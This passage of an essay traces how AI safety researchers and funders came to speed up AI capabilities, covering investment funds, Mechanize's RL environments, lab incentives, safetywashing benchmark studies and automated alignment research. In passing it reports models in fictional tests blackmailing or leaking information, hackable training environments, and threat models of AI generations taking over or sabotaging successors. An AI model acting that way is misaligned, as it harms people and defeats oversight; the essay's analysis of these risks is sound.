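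Within days he was investing again. Early reports described a $400 million investment in an unnamed company working on a bottleneck in chip production. *Situational Awareness invested $500 million in chip startup Source Foundry* (2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, identifies the company and adds that the fund had already committed $100 million to it. Source Foundry aims to make chips by a simpler, cheaper and faster process. A partner at Sequoia, which also invested, said that demand for AI was growing exponentially while chip-making capacity grew only linearly, a mismatch she called the "chip wall".

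The fund returned to the stock market in September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists its holdings at the end of that month. The largest by far was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. SharonAI's shares fell 58 per cent in October and another 11 per cent in November. If the fund kept the whole stake, its value fell to about $165 million, but the fund's filing doesn't show whether it kept the shares.

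Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that Aschenbrenner's fund holds an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, about half of everything it manages. Anthropic is preparing to go public at a target valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The fund has grown from eight staff in June to about 30 and is looking for a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner, now 25, is discussing a return to borrowing and may raise more money in 2027.

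These investments affect AI progress to very different degrees. When the fund buys a listed share from another investor, the company receives nothing, although a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. Money invested in a private start-up pays directly for engineers and machines. Besides backing Source Foundry, the fund co-led a round of more than $500 million for the AI chip designer MatX with the trading firm Jane Street, as Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026) reported in February. If either company succeeds, laboratories will have more compute than they otherwise would, including any with poor safety practices that can pay for it.

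### The argument over who counts

Ngo used the $400 million as an example of "AI safety people" seeking out the investments that speed up AI most. Leo Gao, who co-authored the weak-to-strong paper with Aschenbrenner, agreed with much of Ngo's history but replied that he didn't think of Situational Awareness as safety people at all. Another commenter answered that Carl Shulman was its research director and joint portfolio manager, and had worked at MIRI from 2010 to 2013. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2025 that Shulman was research director, but theportfolio manager title comes only from the commenter.

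Shulman is a harder case for Gao than Aschenbrenner is. By 2009 he was writing about how competition could push AI developers to neglect safety and whether arms control could prevent it. He later wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom. *Racing to the Precipice* models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by skimping on precautions. Extra teams and more hostility between them can both raise the danger. More surprisingly, so can knowing how far ahead the others are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take a risk.

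None of this makes Shulman's current job inconsistent with his views. In a passage Ngo quotes, he argues against pausing AI early because he thinks a pause will do much more good later and governments may be willing to try it only once. Someone who believes this could reasonably want to be rich by then. An investment in AI pays best in the futures where AI moves fastest, which are also the ones where money for safety would be most useful. Philanthropists call this mission hedging. The argument is a good defence of buying listed shares but a poor defence of financing new ways to make chips, because a hedge is supposed to pay out if the danger grows, without increasing the danger itself. Mission hedging also requires a plan for spending the profits on safety, and the fund has not published one.

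Gao was right that the fund's purpose is to make money, and Ngo was right about where some of its people came from. They disagree partly about whether "AI safety people" describes a person's aims or their social circle, and Ngo says the term is now mainly useful for describing the social circle.

### Epoch AI

Tamay Besiroglu helped found Epoch AI in 2022 and became its associate director. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked there as researchers. Epoch measures the inputs to AI, such as the compute used to train each notable model, the price of chips and the supply of text, and uses these measurements to forecast progress. Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI gave Epoch about $2 million in 2022 and about $6.9 million in 2023. The forecasts were supposed to help people prepare, and the founders later gave the same reason for the scaling laws. But the forecasts were equally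 useful to companies deciding how much to invest.

Epoch's independence was in question before the three left. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this until OpenAI announced its results in December 2024. Besiroglu apologised for not being more open.

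### What Mechanize sells

Mechanize opened in April 2025, promising environments, tests and data to bring about "the full automation of the economy". It started with software engineering. It sells reinforcement learning environments, each with a simulated workplace, such as a computer with a company's code on it, and a task, such as fixing a fault in the code. Each environment also has a grader, usually a set of automatic tests, which determines whether the work succeeded.

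During training, a model attempts each task several times, and one common method compares each attempt's score with the average for that task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so a pass counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. An environment therefore stops being useful once models master it, and labs have to keep buying harder ones.

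The founders explained their technical plan in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). They calculated that the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, would have taken a person about six years of continuous work. They thought reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 years' worth of tasks to produce the broad abilities that GPT-3 had gained from text. One way to create such tasks is to have a model rebuild existing programs from a detailed description. A grader can then run both versions and check that they behave identically.

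TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize was offering engineers salaries of $500,000 to build environments, and that Anthropic was already working with it. So Anthropic was getting training material from people who consider its main worry overblown. Good environments can make models safer, and Marks lists less hackable ones among the simple improvements safety researchers should look for. But good environments also give customers agents that can do more of a programmer's job, which is what Mechanize advertises.

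### The case for automating everything

Besiroglu told the New York Times in 2025 that "our goal is to fully automate work" and that the company wanted this to happen as fast as possible. He and his co-founders give three reasons, each a response to a common argument for slowing down.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that AI will take over suddenly. Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that he expected an AI able to do any remote job in about 2045. They disagree most directly with Aschenbrenner about what limits progress. They think it depends on chips, data and experience from real use as well as on clever research, so millions of automated researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. For example, if research effort grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up tenfold (the square root of a hundred) if effort and chips matter equally and can partly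 replace each other. It hardly speeds up at all if every new idea needs its own large experiment.

Barnett has also argued that AI systems with unusual goals would usually gain more by working, trading and using the courts than by starting a war with people. That is plausible while people have something to trade and can enforce the law, but less reassuring in the world Mechanize hopes to create, where AI does all the work and much of the enforcement.

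Their second reason is growth. In a 2023 review written at Epoch, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that it was plausible, but far from certain, that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than three years. Barnett told the New York Times that if society became much wealthier, this "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". That depends on who owns the machines, because people who live on wages wouldn't automatically get a share of the new wealth after losing their jobs.

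The founders give their third reason in *The future of AI is already written* (2025), where they compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". Obstacles can delay the water, but it reaches the same place. Their evidence includes discoveries that several people made independently, and the many tools and institutions that societies developed without contact with each other. They conclude that full automation is coming whatever anyone does, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it.

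Even if they are right about where AI is heading, it still matters when it gets there. They clearly think so, because otherwise they would have no reason to hurry. As with Christiano's defence of RLHF, they then have to count the harms of getting there sooner as well as the benefits. A commenter on Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to claim responsibility for only the good effects of speeding up.

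### How others reacted

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a funder of AI safety research, praised the founders' work at Epoch but thought that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thought Mechanize nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capabilities. That goes too far as a claim about Epoch's published data, which anyone could use, but Epoch's staff had clearly gained expertise that a capabilities company could sell.

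Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch, wrote that, partly for selfish reasons, he cared about AI arriving soon enough to benefit his family and friends, and that he would accept some extra risk for that. So the founders of Mechanize were not complete outliers at Epoch, which many donors and readers had taken to be part of the safety movement.

The market for Mechanize's product has since grown, though no public figures show how many of Anthropic's thousands of environments come from the company. Progress has also been faster than Mechanize's founders expected. OpenAI's prediction loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of several slow decades, although it doesn't yet show what will happen when chips run short.

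### Drift or conviction

| Question | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Mechanize's founders, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How soon? | AGI plausible by 2027, superintelligence soon after | Decades until AI can do all work |
| What is the worst mistake? | Letting China win, or losing control in a close race | Delaying wealth and medical progress |
| Can anyone steer AI? | Yes, a government with a lead | Only its timing |
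| What should people do? | Secure the laboratories and keep America ahead | Automate work sooner |

Aschenbrenner's views have been fairly consistent. He defended faster growth in 2020 and wrote about beating China in 2023, before he had a fund. His forecast changed most. He had helped produce an estimate of a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2043, but by 2024 he thought AGI was plausible by 2027. GPT-4 had appeared in between, which was a good reason to change his mind. But he was already setting up his investment firm when he published the 2024 essay, so he stood to profit from the views in it. The fund also follows only half of the essay, because its investors make money if companies build enormous amounts of computing capacity, whether or not anyone secures the laboratories or pauses for six months at the end.

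Mechanize's founders are an even weaker example of drift. In April 2022, before Epoch's first large grant, Besiroglu and Barnett publicly offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023, after GPT-4 came out and years before it was due. That September, while at Epoch, he argued against an indefinite pause on AI. A donor could have read all of this. Open Philanthropy was paying for forecasts and received them, and a forecaster doesn't need to share the donor's fears. The founders' work changed more than their beliefs did, as they moved from measuring automation to selling tools for it.

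Barnett's concession is also the kind of public accounting that Ngo asks of safety researchers and seldom gets. He lost the bet because AI was moving faster than he had expected, and two years later he helped start a company to speed it up, which shows that being honest about a forecast doesn't necessarily make a researcher more cautious.

Although the two camps disagree about nearly everything, Friedman, Gross and Patrick Collison backed both Aschenbrenner's fund and Mechanize. Both camps also drew on reputations that safety money had helped to build. One commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that *Situational Awareness* would have attracted so much attention if "a random guy" had written it. Aschenbrenner had been one of the few people paid to work on controlling superintelligence, and a few weeks after losing that job he was telling readers and investors how soon he expected it to arrive.

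## How laboratories turn safety researchers into capability leaders

Aschenbrenner and the founders of Mechanize left their safety jobs before they put money or work into speeding up AI. Most of the other researchers in this history advanced capabilities without leaving their laboratories, which gave them larger models, more staff and more authority for work they had chosen at least partly on safety grounds. No manager has to plan this, because each step looks reasonable at the time.

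### Access and authority

A researcher who wants to study the strongest model usually has to help build it, by writing software that divides a model among thousands of chips or tools that collect human judgements. The laboratory needs both for its next product. Geoffrey Irving did capabilities engineering on Gopher because he wanted a model good enough for experiments with debate, and DeepMind had Gopher well before he had a full debate system.

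Managers also find it much easier to reward people for improving a model than for preventing a danger. OpenAI made Dario Amodei vice-president of research while he was pushing for GPT-3. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic says that the impact of doing something is easier to observe than the impact of not doing it. He thinks this biases later assessments towards action, especially action that brings more power. DeepMind's safety team had the opposite problem around 2018, when, as Richard Ngo recalls, it mainly hired people without the usual machine learning background.

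Alignment training makes a model usable, which gives companies another reason to promote alignment researchers. Jan Leike's alignment team ran the InstructGPT project, whose methods went into ChatGPT. One commenter argues that a company can't release a model it can't align, and so can't earn the money to develop the next one. Marks thinks raw intelligence still matters far more to customers. He also says that companies can often assign commercially useful alignment work to researchers with no particular interest in safety. If so, a safety researcher who takes such a job may free somebody else to work on capabilities.

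Ordinary product safety work also draws people in. Ngo writes that OpenAI's early efforts aimed to stop users from generating pornography, including sexual material about children, particularly through the game AI Dungeon. The work later passed to a Safety Systems team under Lilian Weng, which built safeguards and monitoring for OpenAI's products. Most of the company's alignment researchers saw this work as a step towards safeguards against catastrophe. It prevented harm, but OpenAI would have needed it even if nobody there had worried about catastrophe.

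### The end of the Superalignment team

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then have many copies of it work on controlling superintelligence.

The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. That month, people who knew the team's work told Fortune that the team never received the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI put John Schulman, who had led the work on ChatGPT, in charge of alignment research.

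The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's stock of chips triples every year, a fifth of today's stock is less than 1 per cent of what it will have in three years.

In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders backed Amodei when he asked for ten thousand chips. He and the Superalignment team both had a safety argument, but he was also offering the company a much stronger model. The comparison isn't perfect, because by 2023 the team was competing for chips with millions of ChatGPT users. Still, a safety team in a company with a popular product will usually face that competition.

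Closing a team also changes who stays. Ngo, who worked on Miles Brundage's team at OpenAI, says he left mainly because the company dissolved it. He could have stayed, but with much less freedom in his research. If the people who most want that freedom leave each time a team closes, those who remain will be more willing to work on whatever the company needs.

### Silence, pay and equity

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, describes in the comments on *What just happened?* how the company controlled what researchers said. Staff monitored all external communications to keep secrets and protect DeepMind's reputation. If a talk or article might cause controversy online, they refused permission, edited it or gave the researcher training. Anyone who caused controversy anyway could expect a stern email or a meeting, followed by closer monitoring.

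DeepMind told its researchers how to answer questions about extinction. They were to call such worries science-fiction alarmism, say that the company's AI would be "safe by design", mention its expert safety team, and move on to health or climate. It took months of internal campaigning before researchers could acknowledge the risk more freely and the safety team could publish more. Middle managers, not senior leaders, resisted the change, and they didn't know enough about the technology to see that AGI might be near. The former employee declined to say much about DeepMind's distrust of other laboratories, because the communications training still ran "too deep".

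This is one person's memory, but it describes a rule that used the safety team's existence to reassure the public. Outsiders who hear no criticism from a respected safety researcher may conclude that there is nothing to criticise, and then apply for a job. Outsiders and employees sometimes discouraged criticism themselves. Ngo recently discovered that he had strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he was afraid that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

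Pay makes it harder to refuse capability work. One alignment researcher in the same discussion guesses that he could earn ten times as much in a capabilities job. Shares add to this pressure, because they gain value when the company succeeds and an employee may lose them by leaving on bad terms. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the month before, had refused to sign, putting about 85 per cent of his family's net worth at risk. OpenAI dropped the condition after Piper's report.

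### Goal displacement and normalised deviance

Sociologists described similar processes long before AI laboratories existed. Robert Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* discussed the displacement of goals, in which people come to treat a means as an end in itself. One of his examples was American officials who enforced a residence rule without regard to its purpose. They refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole, because he hadn't lived in the United States continuously for five years. He had been away on Byrd's expedition, which was American.

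Ngo similarly suggests sorting alignment research by its distance from the goal. Some researchers work directly on the hardest parts of alignment, as Christiano did in his early theoretical work. Others do work that should make such research possible, which was Christiano's reason for developing RLHF. A third group supports the second, which was Amodei's reason for scaling up language models. If scaling must first make RLHF research more useful, that research must then lead to better supervision, and better supervision must then solve the problem, and each step has an even chance of success, the whole chain succeeds one time in eight. The laboratory gets a larger model even if the chain fails.

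Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how people can drift far from a standard without noticing. The space shuttle's boosters had rubber seals that were not supposed to erode in flight. When engineers found erosion, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more normal, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's rules.

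Anthropic also moved in steps, first keeping its chatbot private, then selling models that weren't the best available, then leading the field. Ngo observes that no employee has publicly resigned over this change. Anthropic never wrote down a promise to stay behind the frontier, so its staff had no definite standard for judging each step, whereas the engineers could at least compare the damage with a written specification.

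In hindsight, almost any organisation that has changed will seem to fit these theories. They are more convincing if safety and capability work overlap enough for people to mistake one for the other, and several studies have tried to measure that overlap.

### How far safety benchmarks measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether AI models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They used the following method:

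1. Give 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense.
2. Find the weighted combination of the results that best separates the models. This serves as a single capability score, and it captured about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. Rank the same models on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely that ranking follows the ranking by capability.

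A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts, for experiments on supervision | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
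| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

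For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general capability and training compute. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

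The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject being measured. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had only 20.1 per cent. The Brier score includes a term that depends on how often the model is right. If one model is right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and both state their confidence correctly, that term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score even though both are perfectly calibrated.

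Ren and colleagues attribute safetywashing to companies wanting to look responsible, researchers wanting grants for safety work, and people tending to treat anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research. They say some papers are only "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like ordinary capabilities research.

The study compares finished models from different developers, and the developers with the strongest models may also have done the most safety training, so it doesn't show that half of safety *research* is capability research. A technique that makes one model more truthful could be real safety progress even if TruthfulQA scores mostly track capability across models. Supervision researchers use QuALITY's questions because they are hard, and the QuALITY paper didn't claim that a high score makes a model safe.

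Later work supports the main finding but complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks for the same property. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse on those benchmarks. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

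Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format agreed more than benchmarks that tested the same thing. They caution that safety concepts may have several independent parts, in which case weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is badly made.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of AI agents, illustrates the problem with test formats and scoring formulas. In R-Judge, a model must judge whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69 on the main measure, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested. Models' general knowledge correlated strongly with their R-Judge results under one scoring method (0.71) but hardly at all under another (0.16). In a separate test, models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or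 leak information in fictional scenarios. Each comparison included only about 20 models, so the exact figures could easily change.

These results help explain why sincere researchers drift into capabilities work. If a manager judges a safety team by TruthfulQA scores, the team will appear to succeed whenever the company trains a larger model, so it has a good reason to ask for one. A team working on sycophancy or knowledge of weapons can't mistake scaling for safety progress, because larger models usually score worse on those problems. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on such problems, which scaling won't solve.

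### Automated alignment research

Work on the Superalignment team's central idea, automating alignment research, continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, which Ngo says has pushed hard on this over the past year, and Ngo expects that Leike had a significant part in it. OpenAI's stated goal is now broader. In September 2026, it said it had achieved an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

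Marks describes the plan in *What just happened?* as a series of AI generations. Each generation must not take over, must not sabotage work on its successor, and must be good enough at that work to help the successor meet the same conditions. Safety researchers can contribute by making each step slightly more likely to succeed. But if each generation has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the conditions, the chance that all ten generations in a row will meet them is about 60 per cent.

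Ngo objects that nobody has a reliable way to tell how close a system is to taking over, so a company could believe the plan was working until it failed. He would rather ask whether an AI gains more power for itself than people gain by using it, although he admits this is hard to define too. He also objects that a model good at alignment research will be good at capabilities research. He thinks such a programme might well have invented reasoning models if it had existed a few years earlier. Leo Gao of OpenAI calls the case for improving models' conceptual research "very tenuous" and wishes the people doing it would stop.

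Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research in August. That figure covers all kinds of research, so it doesn't show how much of the Claude-led work was on safety. AI may well speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

Marks acknowledges that AI speeds up tasks with checkable answers much more than vaguer ones, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Suppose dangerous systems and the means of controlling them are both six years away. If AI triples the speed of capabilities research but only doubles that of safety research, the dangerous systems arrive in two years and the means of control in three.

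One commenter argues that this matters less if AI will eventually do most of the alignment work, perhaps 90 per cent of it, because capable systems can then make up for earlier neglect. That is possible, but only if somebody gives them the time and compute. OpenAI's safety researchers could not get the compute they had been promised, and automated researchers would compete for the same chips. Marks also expects employees to lose influence within laboratories as AI takes over more of the research, so safety staff may find it harder to insist on either.

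### People who held back or left

A history made up only of people who advanced capabilities will make drift look inevitable. Several others faced similar choices and decided differently:

| Who | What they held back or gave up | What their situation lacked |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Publication of most of its research, from 2018 | Large models and customers |
| Members of EleutherAI | Publicity for chain-of-thought prompting | A product that would gain from it |
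| Leo Gao | Work on WebGPT and ChatGPT, while at OpenAI | A project that led to a product |
| Jacob Hilton | A job at OpenAI | After he left, large models and a product |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | A job at OpenAI, and possibly his shares | A part in training models |

MIRI depended on donors and sold nothing, so secrecy cost it little money. But as Ngo understands it, MIRI still tried to build an AGI of its own on different principles, and justified this by the difficulty of aligning ordinary neural networks. In 2020 MIRI announced that its secret research had largely failed, so its secrecy may not have kept much from the world. Marks objects that such policies in general hold back science, because other researchers can't check or build on the results.

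EleutherAI was a volunteer group that released open language models. Some of its members knew early that a model reasons better if its prompt gets it to write out the steps, a technique now called chain-of-thought prompting. Gao says he was one of the main people who pushed the group not to publicise it. Ngo reports that another researcher, known as Janus, knew of it more than a year before it became widespread and also kept fairly quiet. Google researchers published the technique in January 2022, and reasoning models later built on the same idea. Gao doesn't know whether keeping quiet made a difference and isn't sure he would do it again. EleutherAI was also selective in its caution, since it released the parameters of models similar to GPT-3.

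Gao is the most informative case, because he later worked at OpenAI, with its pay, shares and large models. He says he stayed away from WebGPT and studied what happens when a system optimises an imperfect measure too hard. He no longer thinks this research helped much with alignment, but he is confident it did not advance capabilities.

Hilton, by contrast, did work on WebGPT. He later left for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's small theory organisation. A commenter on *What just happened?* considers both men's moves evidence against the idea that alignment researchers mainly want influence. Ngo replies that a few years at a leading laboratory provide most of the money and prestige a person is likely to want, so leaving afterwards means giving up less. Kokotajlo worked on governance, and another commenter points out that it is less clear that he sped anything up while he was there.

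*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* provides a slightly fairer sample, because all six researchers signed it before anyone knew what they would do next. Of the six, Amodei, Schulman and Christiano later did work central to capabilities. Chris Olah kept to studying how networks compute their outputs, and Jacob Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but Olah and Gao suggest that a researcher's project matters more than the employer. Both worked inside laboratories on questions that no product depended on.

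### No credit for restraint

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, explains why there are so few well-known examples. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models were limited by having no scratchpad for reasoning, and how simple software around a model could make it a better agent. Both ideas seemed likely to speed up capabilities, so the group didn't write them up and continued its theoretical work.

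Kulveit says people get "~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if the group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026, when its funding improved. Similarly, he says that Kokotajlo, whom people admire for leaving OpenAI, would never have joined if he had been even more far-sighted, and then hardly anyone would have heard of him.

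The comparison group is also incomplete and hard to correct, because people who quietly declined a job or dropped an idea leave no record, and outsiders can't distinguish them from people who never had the offer or the idea. Oliver Habryka replies that in his own circle, having worked at a laboratory, especially on capabilities, damages a person's reputation. That may be true around LessWrong, but others in the discussion say that the wider community gives former laboratory staff more invitations and respect.

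Commenters suggested two remedies. The first was for researchers to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a dangerous idea, which reveals nothing about it, and release the text once somebody else has published the idea. One person had considered this and decided that writing up an idea well enough to prove its value took too much effort. Another thought the proof would earn little credit, because having an idea is only a small part of making it succeed. The second remedy was to assign blame for harmful work, much as a government taxes pollution. That avoids having to verify things that never happened, but somebody would still have to estimate how much harm each project did.

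## How the researchers judge their own record

Some of these researchers have since said whether they think their work was a good idea. They know the work best, but they also have the most to gain from judging it favorably. Geoffrey Irving and Richard Ngo have been the most critical of their own choices. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano have mostly defended theirs, and several others have commented on only part of what they did.

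### Second thoughts

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 for the British government's AI testing institute. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety work inside a laboratory improves safety but also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day". He was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall. He told TIME in 2024 that even laboratories that want to put safety first "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

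Two years later he took back one of the beliefs he had held when he left, that most of the technical safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, where researchers have the strongest models. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". He thinks that company culture and some groupthink had kept safety teams to a narrow range of strategies, which he had come to see as the whole field. The concession is significant because access to strong models had also been a main reason for building them.

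By 2026 Irving had co-founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. He told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence would most likely arrive in two or three years and that the time to slow down was now, or preferably a while ago. He also said that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave to work for governments, because a company that already has many gains little from one more.

Irving has criticised the laboratories more than his own work there. He discussed "Language Is Enough", the paper he used to argue for language models at DeepMind, mainly as a forecast that came true. He published his doubts only after leaving, and he now runs an organisation that exists partly because he thinks the laboratories' research is too narrow. That doesn't make him wrong, but his views have matched his job equally well before and after he left.

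Ngo judges himself much more harshly. In *What just happened?* he writes that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he is horrified by how sycophantic he used to be. He thinks he deserves little credit for leaving OpenAI and more for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and a smaller reputation. He admits that he can now recommend sacrifice from a comfortable position, which he says should make readers more sceptical of his advice. One commenter added that his contrarian essays have probably earned him more respect than he had at OpenAI.

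### Defences and partial verdicts

In 2026 Amodei reaffirmed his scaling hypothesis on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He also still defends keeping the first Claude private, according to Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026), a summary of another interview. He has been largely right about what scaling would do, but that doesn't settle whether he was right to speed it up.

Irving remembers disagreeing with Amodei about safety in 2018 or 2019, when they sketched the problem on blackboards at OpenAI. He told 80,000 Hours that Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving doubted this would hold once models became more capable than the people supervising them. His later experience with DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow strengthened that doubt. Sparrow had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but after the team trained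 it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems.

He suspects that people who trust models to generalise well are more likely to stay at the laboratories than those who doubt it. If so, the remaining staff are optimistic partly because doubters have left, and outsiders would learn less from surveying them than it seems.

Other people have addressed narrower questions than whether they should have helped build the models. Jack Clark reviewed OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2, Ilya Sutskever changed his mind about releasing AI in steps, and Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's treatment of his safety team. Jacob Hilton published a partial defence of OpenAI before ChatGPT came out. Ngo complains that some of the people with the most influence over the field, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, have hardly written about their own part in this history.

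| Person | Later judgement | Position when giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Uneasy about safety work that speeds up AI | Had left DeepMind |
| Richard Ngo | Deferred too much to powerful people | Had left OpenAI, with money and a reputation |
| Leo Gao | Was right to stay away from WebGPT and ChatGPT | Researcher at OpenAI |
| Sam Marks | Accepts much of the acceleration, but doubts it outweighs the benefits | Leads a research team at Anthropic |
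| Paul Christiano | Brought powerful AI only a few days closer | Had left OpenAI, after signing an agreement not to criticise it |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI foresaw the right misuses of GPT-2, but too early | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Stands by scaling and by holding back Claude | Chief executive of Anthropic |

People with more to lose tend to judge the record more favourably, but Gao is an exception. He agrees with much of the history in Ngo's essay, although he works at one of the companies it criticises. His main conclusion from the essay, however, was that he had been right all along.

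### Ngo's charge

Ngo argues in his August 2026 essay *What just happened?* that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used safety arguments to justify most of the major steps towards today's AI, including larger language models, RLHF and WebGPT. The essay's subtitle is "Pragmatism and Pessimization", and he uses "pessimization" to mean a tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals.

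He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to make a calculation that large. He also thinks safety researchers take their effect on the world more seriously than any other community of their size. But he argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that doesn't hold them to account.

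Claims about what would have happened otherwise are hard to check, so a researcher can usually find one that supports a favoured project. Colleagues could have pointed this out, but Ngo says that safety researchers were afraid to criticise powerful people in public, and that their habit of assuming good faith stopped them from accusing one another of self-deception. Ngo also finds Ajeya Cotra's categories for possible AI models (saints, sycophants and schemers) useful for people.

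Ngo applies this to Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF. Christiano had co-written the InstructGPT study, which reported a very large effect from RLHF, but Ngo says Christiano left it out of his analysis. Ngo now partly doubts the result himself, and thinks that if Christiano doubted it too, he should have said so.

Ngo proposes treating any appeal to very uncertain counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising an employer. A commenter objected that this would require too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. The proposal also depends on judging integrity, which, like the counterfactuals, is hard for outsiders to check.

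Ngo has changed his mind on two points since publishing. One was his accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, which he withdrew after commenters raised the claims that the paper's publication had been delayed.

A commenter also said that Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, had very much liked an early RLHF paper. This surprised Ngo, who moved a little from thinking that the work had gone wrong predictably towards thinking that it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. Another commenter pointed out that the paper was the 2020 study on summaries, not the original 2017 paper. Yudkowsky explained that he had been happy to see researchers realise that the method breaks down under too much optimisation and then measure how much. He was praising a safety measurement, so this is only weak evidence that he thought RLHF itself was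 a good idea.

### Counting the benefits

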